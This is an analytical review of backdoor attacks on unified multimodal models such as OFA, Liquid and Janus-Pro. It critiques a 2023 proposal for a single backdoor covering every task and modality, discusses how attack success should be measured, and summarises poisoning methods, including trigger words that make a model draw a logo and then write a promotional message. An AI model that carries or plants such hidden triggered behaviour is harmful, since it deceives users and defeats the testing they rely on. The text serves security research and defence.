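# Backdoor attacks that aim to work across every task and modality of a unified AI model

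## Unified models, backdoors and how an attack is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a sentence or a pattern in a picture. Without it the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A unified model is one network that handles many tasks and several kinds of data (modalities), such as text and images, in a common input and output format. Engineers used to build a separate model for each task or modality.

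Most backdoor research has dealt with one modality and one task, both known to the attacker in advance. Unified models handle text, images and tasks in one network and one format, so a single trigger might work on all of them, including tasks the attacker knew nothing about. Researchers suggested this in 2023 for a model called OFA. Whether it is plausible depends a good deal on how such models take in pictures and instructions, and on what counts as a successful attack.

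### A backdoor in images and a backdoor in text

Most later work on images starts from the stop-sign example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues pasted a small sticker onto some of the stop signs in a set of photographs, relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector for US traffic signs on the photographs. They tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting networks misclassified 90 to 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On clean photographs, their average accuracy was between 87.1 and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

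*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) demonstrates a backdoor in a text classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One model gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie about the most heinous man who ever lived" a 0.10% chance of being positive. With a meaningless two-letter string inserted in the sentence, a backdoored model gave it a 100% chance. The attackers prepared a poisoned version of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and assumed that the victim would download it and train it further on reviews, which is called fine-tuning. They did not interfere with the fine-tuning itself. When the attackers knew the victim's data, the fine-tuned models scored between 91.5 and 93.1% on ordinary reviews, compared with 92.9% for an unattacked model.

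NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways of planting a backdoor by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some training examples, and somebody else unknowingly trains the model on them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's weights, usually by training or editing a model and then publishing it. The film-review attack is model poisoning. The stop-sign attack has elements of both, since Gu and colleagues planted it with altered examples but assumed an attacker who runs the whole training and hands back the finished network.

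Model poisoners and data poisoners differ mostly in how much freedom they have. A model poisoner can change the training objective, test the result and try again before releasing anything. Kurita and colleagues put the trigger into half of the examples in their poisoning set, which a model poisoner can do unnoticed because nobody else will see that set. A data poisoner has to hide the poisoned examples among other people's data and can't control how the victim trains on them. With either method, someone, not necessarily the attacker, must later put the trigger into the model's input. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked unified models by both methods, using everyday words that a user might type by chance as triggers.

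The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. A rate of 10% was enough in the digit-recognition experiments of Gu and colleagues, and Braun and colleagues needed 1%. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a very low rate can be enough when the dataset is large.

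### How OFA works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *OFA*, presented a model from Alibaba whose name stands for "One For All". It is a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. Tokens are the discrete units, such as word fragments, that a model produces. Every task takes the form of sequence-to-sequence generation: an input *x* and a written instruction *s* go in, and a sequence *y* comes out. Training minimises the same loss whatever the task is,

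$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, s),$$

where θ stands for the weights and *y*<sub>&lt;i</sub> for the output tokens before position *i*. The model thus learns to give high probability to each correct token, given the input, the instruction and the output so far.

The instruction is an ordinary sentence. To get a caption, the user supplies a picture and asks "What does the image describe?" To find an object, the user asks which region a given phrase describes, and the model answers with the position of a box. To classify a review, the user asks whether the sentiment of the text is positive or negative and quotes the review inside the question. Instruction and content therefore reach the model as one string, with no hard boundary between them. The instruction does not always determine the task. Wang and colleagues used exactly the same question for captioning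 and for sorting photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet benchmark, so the fine-tuning data has to teach the model which kind of answer to give. They also found performance without fine-tuning to be "highly sensitive to the design of instructions".

OFA adds no task-specific layer for fine-tuning. With a model such as BERT, the user normally attaches a new output layer for each task, and an attacker who released the model earlier could not have trained that layer. With OFA, the user keeps using the output layer that the attacker trained, although for classification the decoder may choose only among the allowed labels. This reuse is a large part of why OFA looked like a promising target for a general attack. OFA is small by current standards, with 33 to 930 million parameters depending on the version, and was pretrained on eight kinds of task (five combining pictures and text,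 two on pictures alone and one on text alone).

The output comes from a single vocabulary with three sorts of entry:

- Subwords are the word fragments that language models normally use.
- Image codes stand for small patches of a picture. A separate network, trained beforehand, replaces each patch by the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so that a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 codes.
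- Location tokens are coordinates rounded to whole numbers. Four of them give two opposite corners of a box.

Pictures and sentences reach OFA in different forms. An input picture goes through a ResNet, a convolutional image network trained together with the Transformer, which produces one vector of continuous values per patch. The discrete image codes are used only for output. In one pretraining task that used both forms of image data, the researchers blanked out the middle of a picture, gave the model the rest as ResNet features, and trained it to produce the codes of the missing part.

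A word in the input has a number in the vocabulary and its own row in the table of token vectors, and an attacker can tie a behaviour to that row. A patch of an input photograph has no such number or row. A sticker on a stop sign would reach OFA through the ResNet and a trigger word through the table, and the two paths meet only inside the Transformer. Two partial exceptions are location tokens, which can appear in an instruction that asks what a given region shows, for example, and image codes, since the decoder conditions on the codes it has already produced while it draws a picture. Neither lets an uploaded photograph carry a vocabulary token.

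### How later models represent images

OFA was one of several unified models from 2022. DeepMind's Gato ran one network over text, images, video games and robot arm movements, and Unified-IO, from the Allen Institute for AI, produced depth maps and segmentation masks as well as text. The next generation put text and image tokens into one sequence and generated both in a single pass. According to Braun and colleagues, Chameleon showed that one Transformer could do this but took a lot of compute to train from scratch, Emu3 extended the method to video, and Liquid reduced the compute needed by adding image codes to an existing language model. Janus-Pro also generates text and image codes in one pass, but *The Poisoned Conversation* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, notes that it has separate visual encoding paths. It uses one path for the images it interprets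 and another for those it generates, so in this respect it is closer to OFA than to Liquid.

By 2026 researchers described converting images into discrete codes as the early approach. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) contrasts it with hybrids that predict text token by token and produce images by diffusion, which refines noise step by step in a continuous space. In some of these hybrids, one Transformer does both jobs. In others, according to *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), a language model passes its internal vectors to a separate image generator, which makes them less unified.

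BAGEL, a hybrid with one Transformer, encodes an input picture twice, with one encoder for meaning and another for the fine detail that editing requires. Wei, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *PixelUMM* that this roughly doubles the length of the visual input. Their model drops both encoders. It cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and passes each through a single linear layer. Like OFA, *MANZANO* (2025) uses continuous features for understanding pictures and quantised ones for generating them.

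Some models still use discrete input, though. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model that takes in pictures and sound as codes and answers only in text, the reverse of OFA. Its vocabulary has 266,440 entries: 131,072 for text, 131,072 for image codes, 4,096 for audio codes and 200 reserved slots. Even here, the shared vocabulary is one long list in which each modality has its own block of numbers, and no entry stands for both a word and a piece of a picture.

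| Model | How a picture enters | How a picture leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OFA (2022) | continuous ResNet features | discrete codes |
| Liquid (2024) | discrete codes | discrete codes |
| BAGEL (2025) | continuous features from two encoders | continuous values, by diffusion |
| Manzano (2025) | continuous features | discrete codes, then a diffusion decoder |
| PixelUMM (2026) | raw pixels through one linear layer | pixels, by refining noise |
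| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | discrete codes | text output only |

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers usually evaluate a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to match that of an unattacked model so that the user notices nothing. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target behaviour, which for a classifier is normally predicting one chosen label.

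ASR is simple to compute and easy to misread. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, 100 of each, and the attacker's target is "7". Put the trigger on all 1,000 and give them to a model that nobody has attacked and that makes no mistakes. It ignores the trigger and labels the 100 real sevens as sevens, which is an ASR of 10% with no backdoor at all. Now take a backdoor that works on half of the other digits. It adds 450 pictures to those 100 and scores 55%. In general, if the target class makes up a share π of the test set and the attack works on a share *A* of everything else, the score over the whole set is

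$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi + (1-\pi)A,$$

provided the trigger leaves the real members of the target class alone. With two equally common classes the score starts at 50%, and a backdoor that works on 60% of the relevant inputs scores 80%.

For this reason, some papers leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022) and *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) both define ASR this way, and Kurita and colleagues call the same measure "label flip rate". In the digit example, the two scores become the desired 0% and 50%.

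Even with this exclusion, a trigger can raise the score of an unattacked model by changing its answers. If the trigger is a short bar across the top of the digit, many ones will look like sevens. An unattacked model that calls 90 of the 100 ones a seven scores 90 out of 900, which is again 10%. In the stop-sign experiments, the effect was milder, with stickers alone lowering the accuracy of the network trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%.

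The effect can be very large in text. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a writing style, where the attacker rewrites the whole sentence as poetry, for example. Unattacked models gave the target label on 79 to 91% of the rewritten sentences, compared with 8 to 9% when the trigger was a plain inserted pattern. Some of the rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and in others the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the target label was correct.

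Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the ASR of the backdoored model and that of a clean model on the same triggered inputs. For the poetry trigger on film reviews, with BERT, the ASR was 93.35% on the backdoored model and 79.45% on the clean one, so the backdoor accounts for only about 14 points. For the inserted trigger, the figures were 100% and 8.92%, a difference of 91 points. This measure is an improvement, but the clean model's ASR limits how large the difference can be. A trigger that starts at 79% can gain at most 21 points, and the poetry backdoor gained about two thirds of that. It seems best to report both raw numbers along with the difference.

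When a model writes free text or generates images, there may be no target class to exclude, so researchers have to define the target behaviour. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger, and measured ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switched. Their "clean accuracy" was the share of untriggered outputs that did not switch. Unlike benchmark accuracy, this does not measure how well the model performs its tasks, so a model could score perfectly and still have become less capable. They also tested strings that resemble the trigger, to check that only the real trigger activated the backdoor.

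A model like OFA combines all these cases. An unattacked model gives the target answer about half the time on a balanced yes-or-no task, about once in a thousand images on ImageNet, and almost never in captioning if the target is an odd phrase. An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over such tasks means little without the unattacked model's rate on each task.

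## The 2023 proposal for one attack on every task and modality

The idea that one backdoor might cover everything a model like OFA does comes from *Backdoor Attacks to Pre-trained Unified Foundation Models*, a two-page paper and poster by Yuan, Liu and colleagues. The NDSS Symposium (2023), a computer security conference, accepted it along with more than thirty other posters. Conferences use posters for early work, and Yuan and colleagues call theirs "proof-of-concept level research". They report one small experiment and suggest the single attack in a few lines about what to try next.

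### The attacker's goal and knowledge

A company pretrains a unified model and publishes it. An attacker downloads it, trains it on data that include triggered examples, and publishes the altered copy. A user downloads that copy and fine-tunes it on clean data. From then on, anyone who puts the trigger into an input gets the output the attacker chose, while other inputs get normal answers. The aim is a "universal attack", in which the users' models inherit the backdoor "across various tasks of different modalities".

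The attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can use the public datasets from its pretraining. This is realistic for OFA, which Wang and colleagues pretrained only on public data so that others could replicate their work. The attacker does not know which task the user will fine-tune for, whether it will involve text, pictures or both, or what data the user has, and cannot interfere with the fine-tuning. This is harder than the setting Kurita and colleagues assumed, where the attacker at least knew that the victim wanted to classify text.

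Yuan and colleagues name two resulting difficulties. An attacker normally plants a backdoor by minimising a loss that rewards the target output on triggered inputs, and without a known task there is no obvious output to reward. The trigger also has to work on different kinds of input. An image trigger such as a sticker can't be inserted into text, and a text trigger such as a rare word can be inserted into a photograph only as a picture of the word. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) had already planted a backdoor without knowing the later task, but only in language models, and Yuan and colleagues cite their attack, *BadPre*, as a forerunner.

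Yuan and colleagues say little in the two-page paper about how an attacker might get round both difficulties in a unified model. They want a scheme "agnostic of modalities and tasks" and expect to use model poisoning for it. The matching bullet on the poster sheet names two potential routes, "the unified vocabulary of the victim model or the instruction for specific tasks". They give no design for either route and tested neither. Presumably they reasoned that OFA has one vocabulary for all its tasks and an instruction in each, so something planted in either place would still be there whatever task the user picked.

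### The experiment on OFA-tiny

Yuan and colleagues attacked OFA-tiny, the smallest version of the model, on two classification tasks, CIFAR-10 and SST-2. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, with 67,349 for training and 1,822 for testing. The poisoning rate was 0.2 for both tasks.

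The experiments used two triggers on the photographs. One was a cartoon picture blended faintly over the whole photograph, and the other was a red square pasted into the lower right corner. The target label for the photographs was "airplane". For the sentences, the trigger was a rare two-letter string inserted at a random position, similar to the attack by Kurita and colleagues, and the target label was "negative".

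| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 91.35% | 10.35% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 91.23% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-10, pasted square | 91.68% | 85.13% |
| SST-2, no attack | 95.32% | 50.91% |
| SST-2, inserted string | 94.17% | 100.00% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop, 1.15 points on SST-2, is about 21 sentences out of 1,822 and could be chance. The pasted square did worse than the blended picture. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because OFA's training randomly alters pictures, which may sometimes have hidden the corner with the square, but they did not test this explanation.

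Yuan and colleagues define attack success rate as "the classification accuracy of the model on backdoor samples". They must have counted an answer as correct when it matched the attacker's label, since a working backdoor would lower accuracy against the true labels. Their figures without an attack support this reading. An unattacked model that ignored the trigger would score about 91% on the photographs against the true labels, but they report 10.35%.

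That number is close to the share of airplanes in the test set, which is one in ten, and 50.91% is close to the share of negative sentences, which is about half. So the trigger seems to have been on every test input, including those already in the target class.

The formula from the previous section, ASR<sub>all</sub> = π + (1 − π)*A*, can be used to exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. With π = 0.1, the blended picture works on (0.9634 − 0.1)/0.9, or 95.9%, of the photographs that do not show airplanes, and the pasted square works on 83.5%. The corrected figure for sentences is still 100%. The baselines change much more. An unattacked model with 91.35% accuracy calls about 1% of the non-airplane photographs airplanes if it spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong categories. On SST-2, an unattacked model calls about 5% of the positive sentences negative if errors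 are equally common in both directions. All three backdoors are therefore strong, and the published text baseline makes the effect look only about half as large as the corrected increase from roughly 5% to 100%.

The baseline can't show whether the triggers are harmless by themselves. If the cartoon overlay had confused an unattacked model so badly that it guessed at random, the score would also have been 10%. Yuan and colleagues do not report the unattacked model's accuracy on the overlaid photographs, measured against the true labels, which would resolve the question. They also give a single baseline for the two picture triggers.

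A poisoning rate of 0.2 is high. It means poisoning about 10,000 photographs and 13,500 sentences in the two training sets. In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in an image model by altering 121 of 191,000 examples. The rate matters little in this scenario, though, because the attacker does the training.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment does not match the threat model, under which the attacker does not know the user's task or data. The attacker trained on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 and chose target labels from their label sets.

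Yuan and colleagues describe an attack in which a user fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data and the backdoor is supposed to survive. For their experiment, they write that they followed the normal OFA training pipeline with the poisoned data, and they describe no clean fine-tuning afterwards. They seem to have measured the backdoors right after planting them, so their results are little evidence of how much would remain after a user trained the model further.

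No single model seems to have carried both a picture backdoor and a text backdoor, either. The two picture triggers have separate clean accuracies, so they belong to separate training runs. If the models from those runs had also carried a text backdoor, there would be two SST-2 results under attack, but there is only one. This suggests that there were three backdoored models, each attacked on one task.

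Neither picture trigger used the shared vocabulary, because input photographs bypass it. (Yuan and colleagues mention encoding the photographs as text strings, but that is only a way of storing picture files.) The inserted string did go through the vocabulary, as any word would. So OFA can learn an ordinary picture backdoor and an ordinary text backdoor. This was worth checking, since a model trained on so many tasks might not have learned them as easily as a single-purpose classifier does.

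### Three meanings of "modality-agnostic"

Wang and colleagues had used "modality-agnostic" and "task-agnostic" to describe OFA itself, which uses a common format for all data and tasks. Both words become ambiguous when applied to an attack, and the intended meaning matters a good deal.

In the weakest sense, an attack is modality-agnostic if the same procedure works in each modality. The attacker picks one signal for images and another for text, alters some training examples and trains the model. The experiment on OFA-tiny meets this standard. *BadNets* and the film-review attack, taken together, also meet it, even though they are separate attacks on two unrelated models.

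A stricter definition requires one planted backdoor that the attacker can trigger through any type of input the model accepts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their targets, such as PandaGPT, have an encoder for pictures, sound and text, and a small network called a connector that translates between the encoder and a language model. They trained the connector on one altered example and 49 variants of it, all from one modality, so that any input mapped to a small region of the connector's internal space would produce a fixed phrase. Then they computed slight changes to other pictures, recordings and texts that moved them into that region. The phrase appeared for 99.5% of the pictures, 99.2% of the recordings and 99.4% of the texts.

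The attacker has to compute a new alteration for each input, using copies of the encoder and the connector, so there is no single trigger in the ordinary sense. Wang, Bai and colleagues also optimised inputs against a connector without the backdoor, and these produced the phrase for 81.5% of pictures, 98.5% of recordings and 99.2% of texts. The backdoor added 18 percentage points for pictures and less than one point for sound and text. For sound and text, then, the experiment mostly shows how easily an attacker with the weights can steer such a model through its inputs.

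Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, started from a model that already had a text backdoor and altered a picture until it set off the same behaviour, with no trigger word in the prompt. Their attacker needs the model's weights and must know the original text trigger. Still, either text or a picture could activate the same backdoor, which the poster experiment did not attempt.

"Modality-agnostic" can also describe an attack's effects. In the attack by Braun and colleagues, the trigger word makes the model draw a picture containing, for example, a brand's logo, and the picture then leads the model to write a promotional message. Both effects appeared together in 28 to 65% of triggered requests for Liquid and 20 to 90% for Janus-Pro, depending on the target and on how they planted the backdoor. An attack like this can corrupt two kinds of output with only a text trigger, but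 an attacker who doesn't know what inputs the victim's system will take needs triggers that work in more than one kind of input.

### Three meanings of "task-agnostic"

An attacker who knows a list of tasks can poison examples of each. If the trigger then works on all of them, the attack covers many tasks, but this doesn't show that it would work on a task outside the list. The OFA-tiny experiment included two tasks and seems to have used a separate model for each.

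Affecting tasks that were absent from the poisoned training is harder. Abad and colleagues managed it with vision transformers, image models that work out the task from an example. The user supplies a picture, a processed version of it (with the noise removed, for instance) and a new picture, and the model fills in a blank space with the new picture processed the same way. The attacker can put the trigger only in the new picture. One version of the attack degraded only a chosen task, by up to 89.90%. The other made results up to 13 times worse on whatever task the example called for, including tasks that the model had not seen in training. A backdoor can therefore affect more than the tasks used to plant it, but here the same weights performed every task, and no user trained the model in between.

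Yuan and colleagues' threat model requires the remaining sense, in which the user fine-tunes the model for a task the attacker doesn't know about. Several attacks have achieved this within a single modality. For language models and pretrained models in general, *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) reports nearly 100% success on most of six downstream tasks, and *TrojFM* (2024) cut the computing resources needed for a task-agnostic attack on very large language models by at least 30% compared with training the whole model. The attacker in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) poisons an image encoder without knowing which vision-language model somebody will build on it or what that model will do.

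The broadest test of this kind is in audio. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, attacked two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, whose internal vectors other developers use for tasks such as transcription and recognising speakers. They trained each model so that a background sound, such as a siren or a barking dog, pushed those vectors towards one fixed value regardless of what the speaker was saying, leaving little information for any system that relies on them. A single trigger degraded nine tasks after fine-tuning. The attacker had the published weights but neither the pretraining data nor any knowledge of the tasks, which is less than Yuan and colleagues allow their attacker. Yun and colleagues also kept each sound short and quiet enough that it did little harm to systems built on an unattacked model, a check missing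 for the cartoon overlay on OFA.

### The proposal as an argument

The bullet about the vocabulary and the instruction is too short to count as an argument, but it is easy to see what would have to be true for it to work. Call the part of the input that carries the trigger the trigger channel. A single backdoor then covers every task and modality if four premises hold:

1. Every task uses the trigger channel.
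2. The attacker can put the trigger into that channel when the model is in use.
3. One target behaviour does harm in every task.
4. The backdoor survives fine-tuning that the attacker knows nothing about.

The two suggested channels differ on the first premise, which is about the model's design. Every OFA task comes with an instruction, but an input photograph never passes through the vocabulary.

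An attacker may be unable to alter a channel even if every task uses it. In an app that sorts customers' photographs, for example, the developers write the instruction once and the customer supplies only the picture, so an attacker posing as a customer can't put a trigger in the instruction. Wang, Bai and colleagues similarly note that many services accept only some kinds of input, so a backdoor with a picture trigger is useless against a text-only service. In the audio experiments, the attacker can't alter the recording and can only play a sound near the microphone, without knowing when the user will speak.

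The third premise is a problem even for an attacker with full access to the input. Yun and colleagues concluded that no target label makes sense across all downstream tasks. For example, "airplane" is not a possible answer to a question about sentiment. They therefore settled for making every task go wrong. This does widespread harm, but the attacker can no longer choose what the model outputs, and so can ruin a transcript but not make it contain a particular sentence.

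Whether the fourth premise holds seems to depend heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors in models that control robots from pictures and instructions. The attackers put the backdoor only into parts of the network that change little in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on clean data, it still worked 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method.

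The four premises can be put into one expression. Let *T* be a task that the attacker did not know, τ the trigger, and *B<sub>T</sub>* the set of outputs that count as harmful in that task. Let *g<sub>T</sub>* be the backdoored model after a user has fine-tuned it on clean data for *T*, and *f<sub>T</sub>* an unattacked model after the same fine-tuning. The effect of the backdoor on the task is

$$\Delta_T = \Pr\big[g_T(x \oplus \tau) \in B_T\big] - \Pr\big[f_T(x \oplus \tau) \in B_T\big],$$

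where *x* ⊕ τ is an input with the trigger added. The attack is universal if Δ<sub>*T*</sub> is large for every *T*. The first two premises ensure that *x* ⊕ τ exists and that the attacker can produce it. The third ensures that one trained behaviour falls into *B<sub>T</sub>* whatever the task is, and the fourth that *g<sub>T</sub>* still has the backdoor. The subtraction is the comparison with a clean model that Shen and colleagues recommended.

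### The test that nobody has run

A full test would start with one backdoor in one unified model. A second team would pick tasks without telling the attackers, including at least one with text alone, one with pictures alone and one with both. They would fine-tune the backdoored model and a clean copy on the same clean data, add the same trigger to the inputs of each task, and report Δ<sub>*T*</sub> for each task separately, because an average could hide failures. For example, an attack that always works on four text tasks and never on a picture task averages 80%, even though it works only on text.

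As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. The closest ones each cover a part:

| Work | Where the trigger enters | Tasks unknown to the attacker | Clean fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | pictures and text, separate triggers | no | none described |
| Braun and colleagues | text, in the main experiments | no | none in the main experiments |
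| Wang, Bai and colleagues | pictures, sound and text, a new alteration for each input | no | of the connector only, as a defence |
| Abad and colleagues | pictures | yes, without fine-tuning for them | yes, as a defence |
| Yun and colleagues | sound | yes, nine tasks | yes |

The fine-tuning results are mixed. Abad and colleagues found that fine-tuning at best reduced the damage to the target task from 89.90% to 73.46%. Yun and colleagues found that extensive fine-tuning of the whole model can largely undo their attack, though it takes a lot of computing and has to be repeated for each task. In the connector experiment, 20 rounds of clean training lowered the attack's success rate with pictures from 99.5% to 81.0%. Wang, Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor persists, but altered pictures reached 81.5% on a connector with no backdoor, so it isn't clear that the backdoor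 still had any effect. For text, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a harsher schedule, in which the user fine-tunes first on clean examples of the task under attack and then on tasks from other fields.

Together, these results do not show that a universal attack is possible, because the methods that satisfy one premise often make another harder to satisfy. Yun and colleagues covered unknown tasks by not trying to force any particular output. Wang, Bai and colleagues used inputs in three modalities to produce one fixed phrase, but they needed exact copies of the encoder and the connector to compute each alteration, and they assumed that the user leaves the encoder and the language model frozen. A user who fine-tunes the whole model, as OFA's users normally do, changes the network that the attacker's calculations depend on. PandaGPT is also a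 different sort of system from OFA or Liquid. Wang, Bai and colleagues put models with a common token space and a single network in a separate category, and did not attack one.

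## The shared vocabulary as the trigger channel

A shared vocabulary can carry a trigger only in the parts of the input that the model reads as tokens. OFA reads text as tokens, but input photographs bypass the vocabulary. This rules out the most ambitious version of the 2023 proposal for OFA, in which one token would activate the backdoor from either a sentence or a photograph. The limit is somewhat looser for newer models that read pictures as tokens.

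### What a token trigger can reach in OFA

An attacker who ties a backdoor to a rare word fragment can put the fragment into a film review, a question about a photograph or an instruction. A photograph of the written fragment won't activate the backdoor, so the attacker would have to train a second one that responds to how the fragment looks.

One trigger that Braun and colleagues used in *Token by Token, Compromised* replaces the letter "o" in prompts with a Greek letter that looks identical. A reader can't see the change, but the model receives different tokens. This trigger can exist only in text, because the two letters would look the same in a photograph. When the target was only a picture, the trigger worked slightly more often than ordinary words, 57.8% of the time on average compared with 52.5%.

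For some tasks, the vocabulary route and the instruction route are the same. In an app that captions users' photographs, for example, the developers' fixed question is the only text in the input, so a token trigger has to go in that question.

The shared vocabulary covers more of the model's outputs than its inputs. Because Wang and colleagues trained OFA on every kind of output with the same loss, an attacker could use one training procedure to make a text trigger produce a false label, a picture containing a logo, or a box around the wrong object. The attacker would still have to choose a separate target for each kind of output.

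### When the model reads pictures as tokens

*Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) turns a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 1,024 codes and feeds them to a language model in the same way as words. It starts from Gemma, a language model with 256,000 vocabulary entries, and adds 8,192 entries for image codes. Because an input picture then consists of vocabulary tokens, an attacker could tie a backdoor to an image code just as to a word.

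Like Apertus 1.5, though, Liquid has separate entries for text and images, and each image code has its own newly learned vector. An image code will not trigger a backdoor planted on a word unless the training also connects the two.

Attackers also have to supply images as pixels rather than codes. A text tokenizer splits a sentence by fixed rules, so an attacker who types a word knows which tokens will result. An image tokenizer is a neural network, so to produce a particular code, the attacker has to find pixels that the network maps to it.

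This is feasible with a copy of the tokenizer. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that the vectors from which the tokenizer picks its codes moved towards those of a different picture. They changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. A multimodal model then described a bowl of fruit as a resting Samoyed dog and a train at a station as a panda in a zoo. They needed the tokenizer but not the much larger language model that wrote the captions.

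That model had no backdoor. An attacker who can steer an ordinary model this way may have little need to plant one. In the connector experiment by Wang, Bai and colleagues, altered inputs also often worked without a backdoor. Anyone who demonstrates an image-code trigger should therefore run the same altered pictures through a model without the backdoor.

Individual codes may also be too unstable to make good triggers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested attacks on two models that represent a picture with 128 codes. Attacks that failed to change the model's answer still changed an average of 125 codes in one model and 126 in the other. The answer seems to depend on roughly where the vectors lie, and much less on the exact codes. A trigger that relied on one exact code might disappear after a small change to the pixels. Bhagwatkar and colleagues chose their changes to be as disruptive as possible,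 so ordinary compression would probably alter fewer codes. A visible object such as a logo should be a more reliable trigger.

They also reduced the tokenizer's sensitivity by training it to give altered pictures the same vectors as the originals. For a classifier built on one tokenizer, changing pixel values by at most 2 steps out of 255 reduced average accuracy from 84.1% to zero. With the retrained tokenizer, accuracy under the same attack was 60.3%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only to 82.4%. Retraining makes it harder to steer a model with invisible changes, but it would probably not stop a backdoor with a visible trigger, since a useful tokenizer has to represent visible objects.

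### A word, then a picture, then a message

The Token by Token Backdoor Attack (ToBAC), by Braun and colleagues, connects the two parts of the vocabulary through the model's own output. Liquid and Janus-Pro are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it. When such a model draws a picture and then writes about it, the picture is part of the context for the text.

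A user might ask for a picture of a street scene and happen to include the word "proud". The backdoored model draws the scene with a rainbow flag in it. It has also learned to follow pictures of this flag with a promotional message and a link, so it adds both after the picture.

To poison the training data, the attacker needs two kinds of training pair. The first matches a prompt containing the trigger word with a picture containing the target, which teaches the model to draw the target when a prompt contains the word. The second matches a picture containing the target with the attacker's message, which teaches the model to write the message when a picture contains the target. No pair contains both the trigger word and the message. Braun and colleagues used an image editor to add a flag, an anarchy symbol or an invented pear logo to ordinary scenes, and the poisoned pairs made up 1% of the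 training data. The developer still trains the model to predict the next token, as usual.

For model poisoning, Braun and colleagues kept one unaltered copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, with a two-part objective.

The first part, called the hook, ties the trigger word to the picture. The teacher receives a prompt that names the target, such as a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster. The student receives the same prompt with the trigger word in place of the brand. For each position in the picture, the hook measures how much the student's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's, and training reduces the difference. Many image codes are plausible at any position, so matching all the probabilities gives the student more information than a single correct code would. The hook also compares the two models' predictions without the prompt, based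 only on the part of the picture already drawn, which makes training more stable. Half the time, the attacker uses a prompt without the trigger and trains the student to match the teacher's normal output, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

The second part, the link, raises the probability of the attacker's text after a poisoned picture and of a normal answer after a clean one. A weight sets the balance between the two.

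This method needs no outside images, but the teacher has to be able to draw the target. It couldn't draw the pear logo or the anarchy symbol recognisably, so the model-poisoning experiments used the flag, McDonald's branding and smoking. The student can produce the target more often than the teacher does. Unmodified Liquid produced smoking scenes 57.5% of the time when asked for them directly, while a student trained with only the hook produced them for 81.1% of prompts containing the Greek letter.

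The trigger need not be related to the target. When the target was smoking, the trigger word "pillow" produced both the picture and the message 66.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% for "tobacco".

### How often the text follows the picture

Braun and colleagues tested each backdoored model on 1,000 prompts. An AI classifier checked the pictures for the target, and a text search checked the answers for a keyword from the attacker's message, such as its link. The joint attack success rate (joint ASR) is the share of prompts for which both appeared. Data poisoning on Janus-Pro produced both the lowest joint ASR, 20.3%, and the highest, 90.3%. Model poisoning produced 43.3% to 65.1% on Liquid and 35.0% to 41.1% on Janus-Pro. Models without a backdoor scored zero.

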